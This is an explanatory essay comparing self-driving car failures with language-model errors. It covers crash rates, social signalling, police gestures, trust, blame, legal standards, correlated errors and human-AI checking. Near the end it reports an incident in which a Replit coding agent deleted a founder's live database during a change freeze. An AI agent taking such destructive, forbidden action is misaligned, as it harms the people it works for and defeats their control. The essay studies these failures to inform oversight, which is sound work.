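| Automated test cars, all companies | 17.2 | 14.2 to 20.7 |
| Waymo, mainly in Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5 to 14.0 |
| Cruise, in downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5 to 56.0 |
| Human drivers, everywhere | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.4 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0 to 16.0 |

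Overall, other vehicles hit the test cars almost five times as often as they hit human-driven cars. Much of that gap reflects where the test cars were driving. In business and industrial areas, the rate for human-driven cars is twice their overall rate, and its interval overlaps with Waymo's. Cruise's rate was far above every human figure, but the human figure for urban areas is too uncertain to be a good comparison for the centre of San Francisco.

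Goodall also found that other vehicles were more likely to hit a test car that had already stopped than one that was moving. He concluded that where and when the cars stopped at junctions was a more plausible cause than unusually hard braking. A driver waiting to turn right may look left, see a gap in traffic, and pull forward, assuming the car in front has taken it. *Automated Driving System Collisions*, another early study based mainly on California reports, similarly suggests that conservative driving may differ from what people nearby expect.

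These results are now out of date. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the true difference could be zero. This is compatible with Goodall's finding because Goodall counted even the lightest contact, while Teoh and colleagues counted only police-reportable crashes. They judged only 14% of collisions possibly reportable when the automated vehicle was stopped, compared with 43% when it was travelling at 11 to 44 mph. Other drivers could therefore still be tapping stationary robotaxis unusually often without affecting the newer figure much. Waymo's software has also changed a great deal since 2020. At least for Waymo, the evidence no longer supports the claim that self-driving cars are rear-ended more often in police-reportable crashes.

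### A stop that means "after you"

Most broken expectations lead to confusion rather than collisions, so they don't appear in crash data. Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied them on video in *The Halting Problem*, which the University of Copenhagen describes in *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The researchers took 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly by enthusiasts riding in the cars, and examined particular encounters in detail.

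In one case, a family of four was standing at the kerb of a residential street with no crossing. A self-driving car slowed down as it approached. The two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving and they had to jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolled down the window and said, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

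The car may have detected all four people correctly throughout. Slowing for pedestrians is sensible, and so is setting off when nobody has crossed for 11 seconds. But people assume a stopped car is letting them cross, and the longer it waits, the surer they are. The family waved the car on, but it stayed where it was, which they apparently took to mean that they could still cross. By the time they started to, the car was no longer waiting for them. A human driver would either have gone at the wave or waited until the family was across.

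Ordinary four-way stops cause similar trouble. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes cars that stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. By the time they go, another driver has sometimes given up waiting and set off too, so the self-driving car stops again. Human drivers read intentions from small movements, such as a car creeping forward or slowing slightly, and respond within a fraction of a second. A car that decides late therefore misleads other people about what it will do, even if its decision is correct.

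Drivers also read meaning into the gaps between cars. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren’t, Argues Computer Scientist* gives another of Brown's examples, in which two self-driving cars waited at a red light with a gap between them. The rear car was only keeping its usual safe distance, but people seldom leave that much room at a light, so a human driver took the gap for a polite invitation and tried to merge into it.

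Brown and his colleagues have proposed that designers treat five elements of a car's motion as signals: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. A car can combine these to make an offer, accept one, or show urgency. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses for the same project, points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A person who pauses to think is still communicating, usually hesitation or deference. Pelikan would like a vehicle to detect when people are making room for it and to accelerate quickly enough to take the opportunity.

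The videos are good evidence that these misunderstandings happen and of how they unfold, but not of how common they are. Enthusiasts choose what to upload and have little reason to post an uneventful four-way stop. The footage also mixes driverless taxis with Teslas that had a person at the wheel, and all of it predates April 2023.

### People who direct traffic

Pedestrians at the kerb can wait, but a police officer standing in a junction relies on drivers to obey a raised hand. Tandon and colleagues explain that drivers learn to recognise authority from uniforms, gestures, flashing lights and barricades, and to follow it even when it contradicts the traffic signals. Training data for automated vehicles contain few such scenes, and the usual stages of perception, planning and control include no explicit step for handling a person's instructions.

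Several failures of this sort are on public record. In 2022, San Francisco police stopped an automated car that was driving at night without headlights. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Witnesses at a California hearing in 2024 described one automated car that drove away from police during a vehicle stop, and others that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Waymo's 2026 recall over junctions where police direct traffic by hand shows that the problem continued after those early fleets.

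Even if a driverless car usually interprets gestures correctly, an officer can't easily tell whether it has recognized a particular one. When an officer waves at a human driver, the driver nods, raises a hand or looks back, so the officer knows before the car moves that the driver has seen the signal. A driverless car normally gives no such sign, so the officer has to watch what it does, and perhaps stand in front of it to be sure. If it has misinterpreted the signal, the officer must contact remote assistance, which takes time and attention away from the emergency. A system that followed 95% of hand signals would still be hard to work with, because nobody at the scene could tell in advance which signals it would miss.

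Better gesture recognition would help, and so would a visible signal, such as a light or message, that the car had registered a command. More broadly, the draft standard IEEE P3474 proposes typical encounters, including some where the right of way is unclear, according to Tandon and colleagues. It also proposes ways to measure whether people can understand and predict what an automated vehicle does in these encounters, so a car could fail the test even if it had never hit anything.

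### Driving more like the locals

One way to meet other road users' expectations is to make self-driving cars drive more like people. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, as saying that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick says Waymo needed to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He also notes that road rules can conflict. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, so Waymo's cars will now cross the line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

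This helps with some of the problems in Brown's videos. One passenger used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but told Bindley that the cars now manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver. But police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. Bindley also reports that a Waymo at a four-way stop set off alongside the car in the next lane instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling.

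Some local driving customs help people predict each other, such as setting off promptly when it is your turn and not leaving a car's length empty at a red light. Others only save the driver time, such as rolling through a stop sign. (An acquaintance of one San Francisco resident reported a Waymo doing this, though Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.) Copying the first kind makes a car easier to understand, but copying the second means taking the deliberate risks that IIHS warned designers against in 2020. The two are hard to separate when software learns from recordings of human driving, because the same drivers do both.

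The public could instead adapt to the cars. In one respect, a fleet should be easier to learn than a city's human drivers, because thousands of cars look alike and share the same habits. Some people do seem to be learning. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian in San Francisco, told Bindley he was "taken off guard" when he crossed in front of a Waymo and it began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its bonnet. This suggests he had come to expect gentler driving from a Waymo, since many human drivers do the same thing and he would probably have thought little of it from them.

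His experience also shows the weakness of relying on the public to adapt. A software update can change how every car in a fleet behaves within two weeks, with no visible sign of the change. People who learned the old behaviour are then worse off than people who never learned it.

People may also learn to take advantage of robotaxis' caution. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that once people realise robotaxis always yield, pedestrians will cross wherever they like, cyclists will stop checking before they merge, and delivery drivers will double-park in front of them. This is only a forecast, but the incentive is real. It would be weaker if the cars were a little more assertive and sometimes went first. The habit could be deadly if people carried it over to human drivers. Someone who steps out in front of a robotaxi without looking may find that the car behind it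 has a human driver, or that the white Jaguar they took for a Waymo was not one.

### Trust after an easy failure

People also judge these cars, as passengers, voters and jurors, and a foolish-looking error may affect their judgement more than its consequences justify. The classic experiments on this are in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006). Participants searched for targets on a screen with help from an automated aid. In the first study, the aid missed targets either on trials that people found easy or on trials they found difficult. The second study also compared misses with false alarms.

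In both studies, people who had seen the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall as a result. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The participants' reasoning would have been sound if the aid had been a person, because someone who can't spot an obvious target is unlikely to spot a hidden one. But that reasoning works only if people and machines find the same things hard, and the low error consistency between people and image-recognition software suggests that they often don't. Suppose a person is right in 60% of difficult cases and an aid in 90%, but the aid also fails in a few easy ones. The person should overrule the aid when the answer is obvious and accept its advice otherwise. Someone who ignores the aid entirely loses 30 percentage points of accuracy on the difficult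 cases.

This result applies only partly to robotaxis. The participants could overrule the aid, whereas a passenger cannot correct a robotaxi's perception and can only decide whether to get in, and finding targets on a screen is not dangerous. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that viewers who see a video of a robotaxi hitting a utility pole will doubt its ability to handle a child running into the road, even though hitting the pole is little evidence of how it would respond to the child.

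Trust also depends on where an error occurs. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) had people experience simulated journeys in which the car explained its actions, sometimes misstating what it was doing or why. How much these errors damaged trust depended on the driving context, including how difficult and potentially harmful the situation seemed. The errors were in the explanations, not the driving, but the results suggest that the same mistake will damage trust in a company more beside a school than in an empty car park.

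### Who gets the blame

Participants in a study by Awad and colleagues (2020), *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, blamed the human more than the machine when both had erred. They were asked about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some cases the primary driver was doing the right thing until the secondary driver wrongly intervened, so only the secondary driver had erred. In others the primary driver made a mistake and the secondary driver failed to correct it, so both had erred.

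When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver more, whether person or machine. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The researchers worried that juries might therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules would regulate shared control better than court cases.

The Tempe crash seems to fit the second pattern, since Uber's software and its operator both failed. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. They did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. One case can't confirm an experimental result, and prosecutors may have had a clearer legal case against a person watching television than against a company with badly designed software. But most of the formal blame went to the operator, whose error was the more familiar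 one.

A driverless car has no human driver to share the blame, and in that case the bias may reverse. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, described crashes that were someone else's fault. Participants still held the maker of an automated car more liable than a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position. The researchers attribute this to the automated car attracting attention, which leads people to imagine what it might have done differently.

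In these experiments, people seem to judge automation less harshly when there is a careless person to blame, and to demand more of it when there isn't. The results therefore don't show a simple prejudice against machines. Neither study had people compare a strange error with a familiar one that did the same harm, which would be the most direct test of whether strangeness itself attracts blame.

### The careful and competent driver

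Under the law in Great Britain, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below that and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. This standard is higher than average driving, since the average includes drunk and distracted people.

The standard also makes no allowance for inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the same standard of care as a qualified one, because the risk to others is the same.

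The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 extends this idea to software. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with the vehicles than without them. The second aim concerns total harm. The first can be read in two ways:

- As a statistical test, it would compare a fleet's crash rate with the estimated rate of careful and competent drivers. A fleet could pass despite some bizarre errors, as long as they were rare enough.
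- As a test of conduct, it would ask whether such a driver would have done what the car did on a particular occasion. The Phoenix pole crash would fail, however good Waymo's totals were.

British courts judge human drivers by their conduct, and Koopman applied the same test to the Santa Monica crash. A regulator deciding whether to authorise a whole fleet can hardly avoid using statistics as well. In June 2025 the government announced that pilots of small driverless taxi and bus services could begin in spring 2026, and that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

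UN vehicle rules, which many countries outside North America apply, use nearly the same phrase. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and requires that they cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Guidance attached to it describes a "competent and careful" driver numerically. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 metres per second squared (0.774 g). In the example of the two cars at 50 km/h, this total delay of 1.15 seconds would leave a gap of about 5 metres.

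UN negotiators have since drafted a wider regulation for automated driving systems, which again uses the competent and careful driver as the standard, and planned to put it to a vote in June 2026. A numerical model of this driver is easy to apply to a car cutting in, but much harder to write for a police officer's wave or a family hesitating at the kerb, because responding well to these depends on understanding other people.

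### Whether a strange error should count for more

Suppose two crashes cause identical injuries. In one, a car hits a pedestrian who ran out from behind a van, and in the other, the pedestrian had been in plain view for five seconds. Many people would find the second crash worse, and there are reasonable arguments for that view.

When a car hits something in plain view, it has a fault that the whole fleet probably shares. For example, one low-speed collision with a pole in an alley exposed a defect in 672 cars. A collision that no competent driver could have avoided reveals little about the car.

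Second, strange errors are harder for other people to protect themselves against. Parents teach children to watch for speeding cars and to make sure that drivers have seen them, but can't teach them to anticipate a car that detects them clearly and misclassifies them.

The third argument is about fairness. Pedestrians did not agree to take part in developing robotaxis, and a pedestrian who has followed every rule has a strong complaint against a company whose car hits them when any competent driver would have stopped.

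The main argument against giving strange errors extra weight is that an injury is equally harmful whatever caused it. A city that gave them extra weight could end up choosing more injuries. For example, one fleet might kill ten people a year through familiar errors, and another might kill six through errors that no competent person would make. If the city counted each strange death twice, the second fleet would score twelve against ten for the first, so the city would choose the first fleet and four more people would die each year.

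The phrase "no competent person would make" also covers much more than machine errors. No careful and competent driver drives drunk or reads messages at 60 mph. By the legal standard, these are among the worst errors on the road, yet people are used to them. Giving extra weight only to machine errors would penalize them for being unfamiliar. Anyone who wants extra weight for errors below the standard of a competent driver should apply it to drunk drivers too, which would make human driving look worse.

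The arguments about information and self-protection are sound, but they are about harm rather than strangeness itself. A strange error is a reason to expect more crashes of the same sort, and a car that others can't predict may cause crashes without touching anyone. Both belong in the estimate of how much harm a fleet will do, so a separate penalty for strangeness would count them twice. Engineers should still investigate strange errors first. A robotaxi that drives over a kerb for no apparent reason and damages only a tyre deserves more of their time than an unavoidable collision that wrecks two cars.

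The complaint about fairness can't be converted into expected harm in this way. It is a good reason for a company to compensate the injured person fully, and for a court to treat the company like a driver who fell far below the standard. But it doesn't justify preferring the fleet that kills ten people, because the four additional victims would have done nothing wrong either.

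## What driving errors suggest about AI failures in general

Some people make much the same claim about AI as a whole. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders set it out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), which is mainly about large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They think AI mistakes stand out for their weirdness, more than for how often they happen or how much harm they do. The argument goes roughly like this:

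1. Human mistakes cluster. They come at the edge of what a person knows, and become more common when the person is tired or distracted.
2. People often know where their knowledge ends. Someone who gets calculus problems wrong will also answer "I don't know" to some of them.
3. AI mistakes fall almost evenly across topics, and a model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.
4. People built their checks around human mistakes, so AI mistakes can slip past them.

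Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes after doing one task for too long, but rotating software would be pointless. Other checks work whoever made the mistake. Counting the instruments after an operation would reveal a missing clamp whether a surgeon or a robot had left it in the patient. But a driving examiner who watches someone merge and park assumes that the same person could cope with a chain across a car park. That is a fair assumption about people, but not about robotaxis.

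In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that chatbots guess the next word and driving systems guess the next steering input from statistical patterns, without understanding the situation. This is a reason to expect them to fail in similar ways. In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected the lidar's correct detection of the bus.

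Language models make a similar mistake with riddles. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple questions. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, overlooking a detail the researchers had changed.

Cummings's explanation fits perception and prediction best. It does not cover rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as Uber's one-second pause before braking or Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Those rules worked as written, but in situations the engineers had not thought through. Engineers could also find and change them, whereas no single line of code makes a language model misread a riddle.

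### Where the errors fall

Driverless vehicles' errors follow patterns. In NHTSA's crash review, the vehicles hit far fewer parked cars than chains, debris and other objects. Known errors also cluster where people direct traffic informally, with a raised hand, a row of cones or a police car weaving across the lanes. These errors seem random to an onlooker because they occur in situations that have few training examples or that the developers' rules don't cover, and people often handle those situations without trouble.

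This clustering probably looks stronger in the public record than it is, because people report odd behaviour more readily than an ordinary misjudged gap. But that reporting bias would not explain why parked cars appear so rarely among the collisions that companies must report.

Language models' errors cluster too. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and had each model answer every question six times. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The models averaged 98% on mathematical questions and 83% on visual ones, while people did best on the visual ones. Across 19 narrower types of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). People and models answered somewhat different sets of questions,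 so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

Within a family, the errors look much more scattered. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions, and the model got the other three right every time. But different models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial layout, 15 of the 18 models did. Something about that question evidently misleads models, but it would be hard to guess in advance which of the four would do so.

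Schneier and Sanders therefore seem to be wrong about broad topics, at least for current models, but close to right about individual questions.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so the error rates do not describe everyday use. The questions were not trivial for people either. Individuals working with pen and paper correctly answered 91% of the final questions they tried, compared with 98% for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

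### Signs of doubt

Driverless cars sometimes signal uncertainty, as Waymo's did when they sent queries to remote staff about dark traffic lights and a school bus. But Uber's software in Tempe gave the operator almost no warning, although its label for the pedestrian kept changing.

Language models can predict their own failures to some extent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, but that most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. But in *SciPredict* (2026), which covers forecasts of scientific experiments, the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy, while people's confidence did.

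However, a model's stated confidence may not be the best measure. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models choose between a real summary of a neuroscience study and an altered one. The researchers calculated how much more predictable one text was than the other to each model, instead of asking the model how sure it was. The larger that difference, the more often the model was right.

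Companies' models also differ in how readily they express doubt. When Anthropic's models failed a question in Kelly and colleagues' test, they hedged or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it isn't clear that a hedge helps users spot wrong answers.

### Guessing what a system can do

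AI abilities are less even than human abilities, but people judge both in much the same way. It is safe to assume that a colleague who can explain multivariable calculus can also do arithmetic, but not that an AI can. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) credits the term for this unevenness, "jagged intelligence", to Andrej Karpathy, a former head of self-driving technology at Tesla. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the flaws in AI abilities as "local" and "opaque", so a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well.

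*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), is an early study of these inferences. The researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements. In one example, people who saw a model correctly track Claire's position in a football team through several swaps became more confident that it could do the same for Alice, but it could not.

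Vafa and colleagues then used a statistical model of these judgements to score how well eight language models matched people's expectations. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest for users willing to rely on a model that was probably right, but lowest for users who wanted 99% confidence. This suggests that people can trust a strong model too much when mistakes have serious consequences. The eight scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, however, so the result deserves some caution. The models are also long out of date, though people's habits of inference may have changed less.

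More recent work supports the basic idea. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people often judge AI from a few interactions, and that some misjudgement will remain no matter how much they learn.

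However, foolish errors may not put people off more than other errors do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports an experiment in which 577 people used an AI tool for drawing diagrams, with errors planted in its work. People used the tool less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. This conflicts with the 2006 experiments in which people lost more trust in an aid that failed on easy targets. Experience with chatbots may have taught people to expect uneven performance, or a badly drawn diagram may matter too little to put them off.

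The same problem affects anyone deciding whether to trust a robotaxi. Twenty smooth rides with a human driver are decent evidence of general good sense, but the same number in a robotaxi is good evidence only of how it handles ordinary streets. They provide little evidence of how it would handle a flooded road or a backwards pickup.

### When two checkers beat one

When a person and a machine check the same work, it can help if they make different kinds of errors. Suppose each misses 5% of mistakes, and a mistake gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 0.25% of mistakes get through (0.05 × 0.05). If they miss exactly the same mistakes, 5% get through, the same as with one checker.

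Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula:

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two checkers who each miss 5%, it gives:

| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Mistakes that both miss |
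|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 5% |

Gorbett and colleagues used models' internal activity to measure whether they classified claims as true or false, and the middle correlations are averages from those measurements. A second model from a different family catches slightly more mistakes than one from the same family, but six times as many still get through as with independent checkers. In Gorbett and colleagues' own data, where miss rates varied, mixing families made no consistent difference.

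A less accurate second checker can be the better choice if its errors differ enough from the first checker's. Suppose the first checker misses 5% of mistakes, and the second could be either a model that misses 3%, with a correlation of 0.4 between its misses and the first checker's, or a person who misses 10% independently. Adding the model lets 1.6% of mistakes through, while adding the person lets only 0.5% through. Using two checkers also produces more false alarms, as using two sensors does when either can trigger braking.

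In Yáñez and colleagues' neuroscience task, language models were slightly more accurate than human experts, but adding a person improved every team of models. One person and one model also did better than two models. The teams needed a way to settle disagreements, so the researchers gave more weight to whichever member was more confident. They chose older models that were not too far ahead of people, and they expect the benefit to shrink as models improve.

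Medical diagnosis gives a similar result. Zöller and colleagues studied more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, according to the science news service idw. Groups that combined several people with several AI models were the most accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to people and AI making systematically different errors, but cautions that the researchers used case descriptions, not real patients.

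These gains depend on the person actually checking. The software and the operator in Tempe had very different weaknesses, but this didn't help while the operator was looking at a phone. The person also needs time to check, which a reviewer of medical cases has and a driver about to hit someone does not.

### When models make the same mistakes

A shared error in driving usually stays within one company's fleet, but language models from different companies also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models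 Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved.

Part of this overlap may come from the questions. If an answer key is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, and a tempting wrong answer could fool people as well as models. Kim and colleagues' measure is also stricter than error consistency because it requires the wrong answers to match.

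Still, because the models' errors overlap, a vote among them is much less useful than it appears. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that no method of choosing among models' answers can succeed when every model is wrong.

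Voting often falls well short even of that limit. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

Correlated errors can also harm people who never use the models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

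### Whether AI errors are becoming more human

Some evidence suggests that stronger models fail in more human ways. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. In one experiment, 60% of people concluded that Mary has an ace, which does not follow. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 38 models 383 problems designed to provoke such errors. Models with higher general ratings tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predicted human fallacy, though the correlation was modest (0.36). *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports similar inconsistencies in how people and language models handle everyday reasoning.

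LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared human and model errors on puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. They reconstructed about half of the wrong answers as short computer programs. Both people and models tended to settle on rules that were too simple or fitted only some of the examples. Classifiers could usually tell human errors from those of the weaker models, scoring 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. They scored only 0.57 to 0.63 for models more accurate than people.

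But people and models mostly had trouble with different puzzles. The correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. A model can therefore make a humanlike error where a person would not. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that the visual questions easiest for people were hardest for the models.

Any resemblance between AI and human errors may also be temporary. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that language models' errors resembled people's only when the models were neither too weak nor too strong. Weak models failed on easy and difficult sentences alike, and strong ones understood both.

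*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt. It divides a model's error into bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer each time, and variance, the tendency to give different ones. The longer the models reasoned, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but often less consistent on hard ones. Inconsistency makes errors harder to predict, though not necessarily less human, since people are inconsistent too. The models date from 2025, but in Kelly and colleagues' newer test, inconsistency still accounted for roughly half of the models' shortfall in reliability.

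The evidence best fits the view that AI reasoning errors are becoming more human in form, while perception errors, and the places where errors occur, remain different. These differences may be fortunate, because people often spot odd mistakes more easily than ones they would also make. Schneier and Sanders suggest training AI to make more human-like mistakes, so that existing checks would catch them. Such mistakes are easier to anticipate, but a model's misses would then be more likely to coincide with its reviewer's. If each misses 5% of cases, raising the correlation between their misses from zero to 0.36 would let nearly eight times as many mistakes through.

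### What other uses of AI lack

Driving is unusually easy to study. Waymo publishes its mileage, companies must report crashes, and a collision leaves little doubt about whether something went wrong. Most uses of AI have none of these advantages. Bad legal advice from a chatbot can look just like good advice, and outsiders seldom know how many questions the chatbot answered well.

Existing records are patchy. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. In one, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes. The incidents came from two public collections that rely on media reports. One collection had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If the two collections gathered incidents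 independently, there were about 20 × 16 / 6 = 53 such incidents in all, and the collections recorded 30 of them. The true number is probably higher, because both miss incidents that never reach the news.

Test scores cannot replace mileage either. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* explains that a benchmark measures one mix of tasks, while each organisation has its own. Suppose a model gets 99% of text questions and 80% of picture questions right. It would score 97% on a test with nine text questions for every picture question, but it would be right only 82% of the time for a company with the opposite mix.

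Models also change faster than researchers can describe them. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026 and published in November. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out between those dates. Before the final test began, Google had retired one of the models they used to develop the questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had about a 50% chance of getting a whole family of questions right on four attempts at each, while its successor, Fable 5.2, had a 74% chance. Any list of odd errors goes out of date quickly, and publishing the questions can speed that up because they may end up in the next models' training data. Kelly and colleagues have therefore kept 432 of their 544 questions private.
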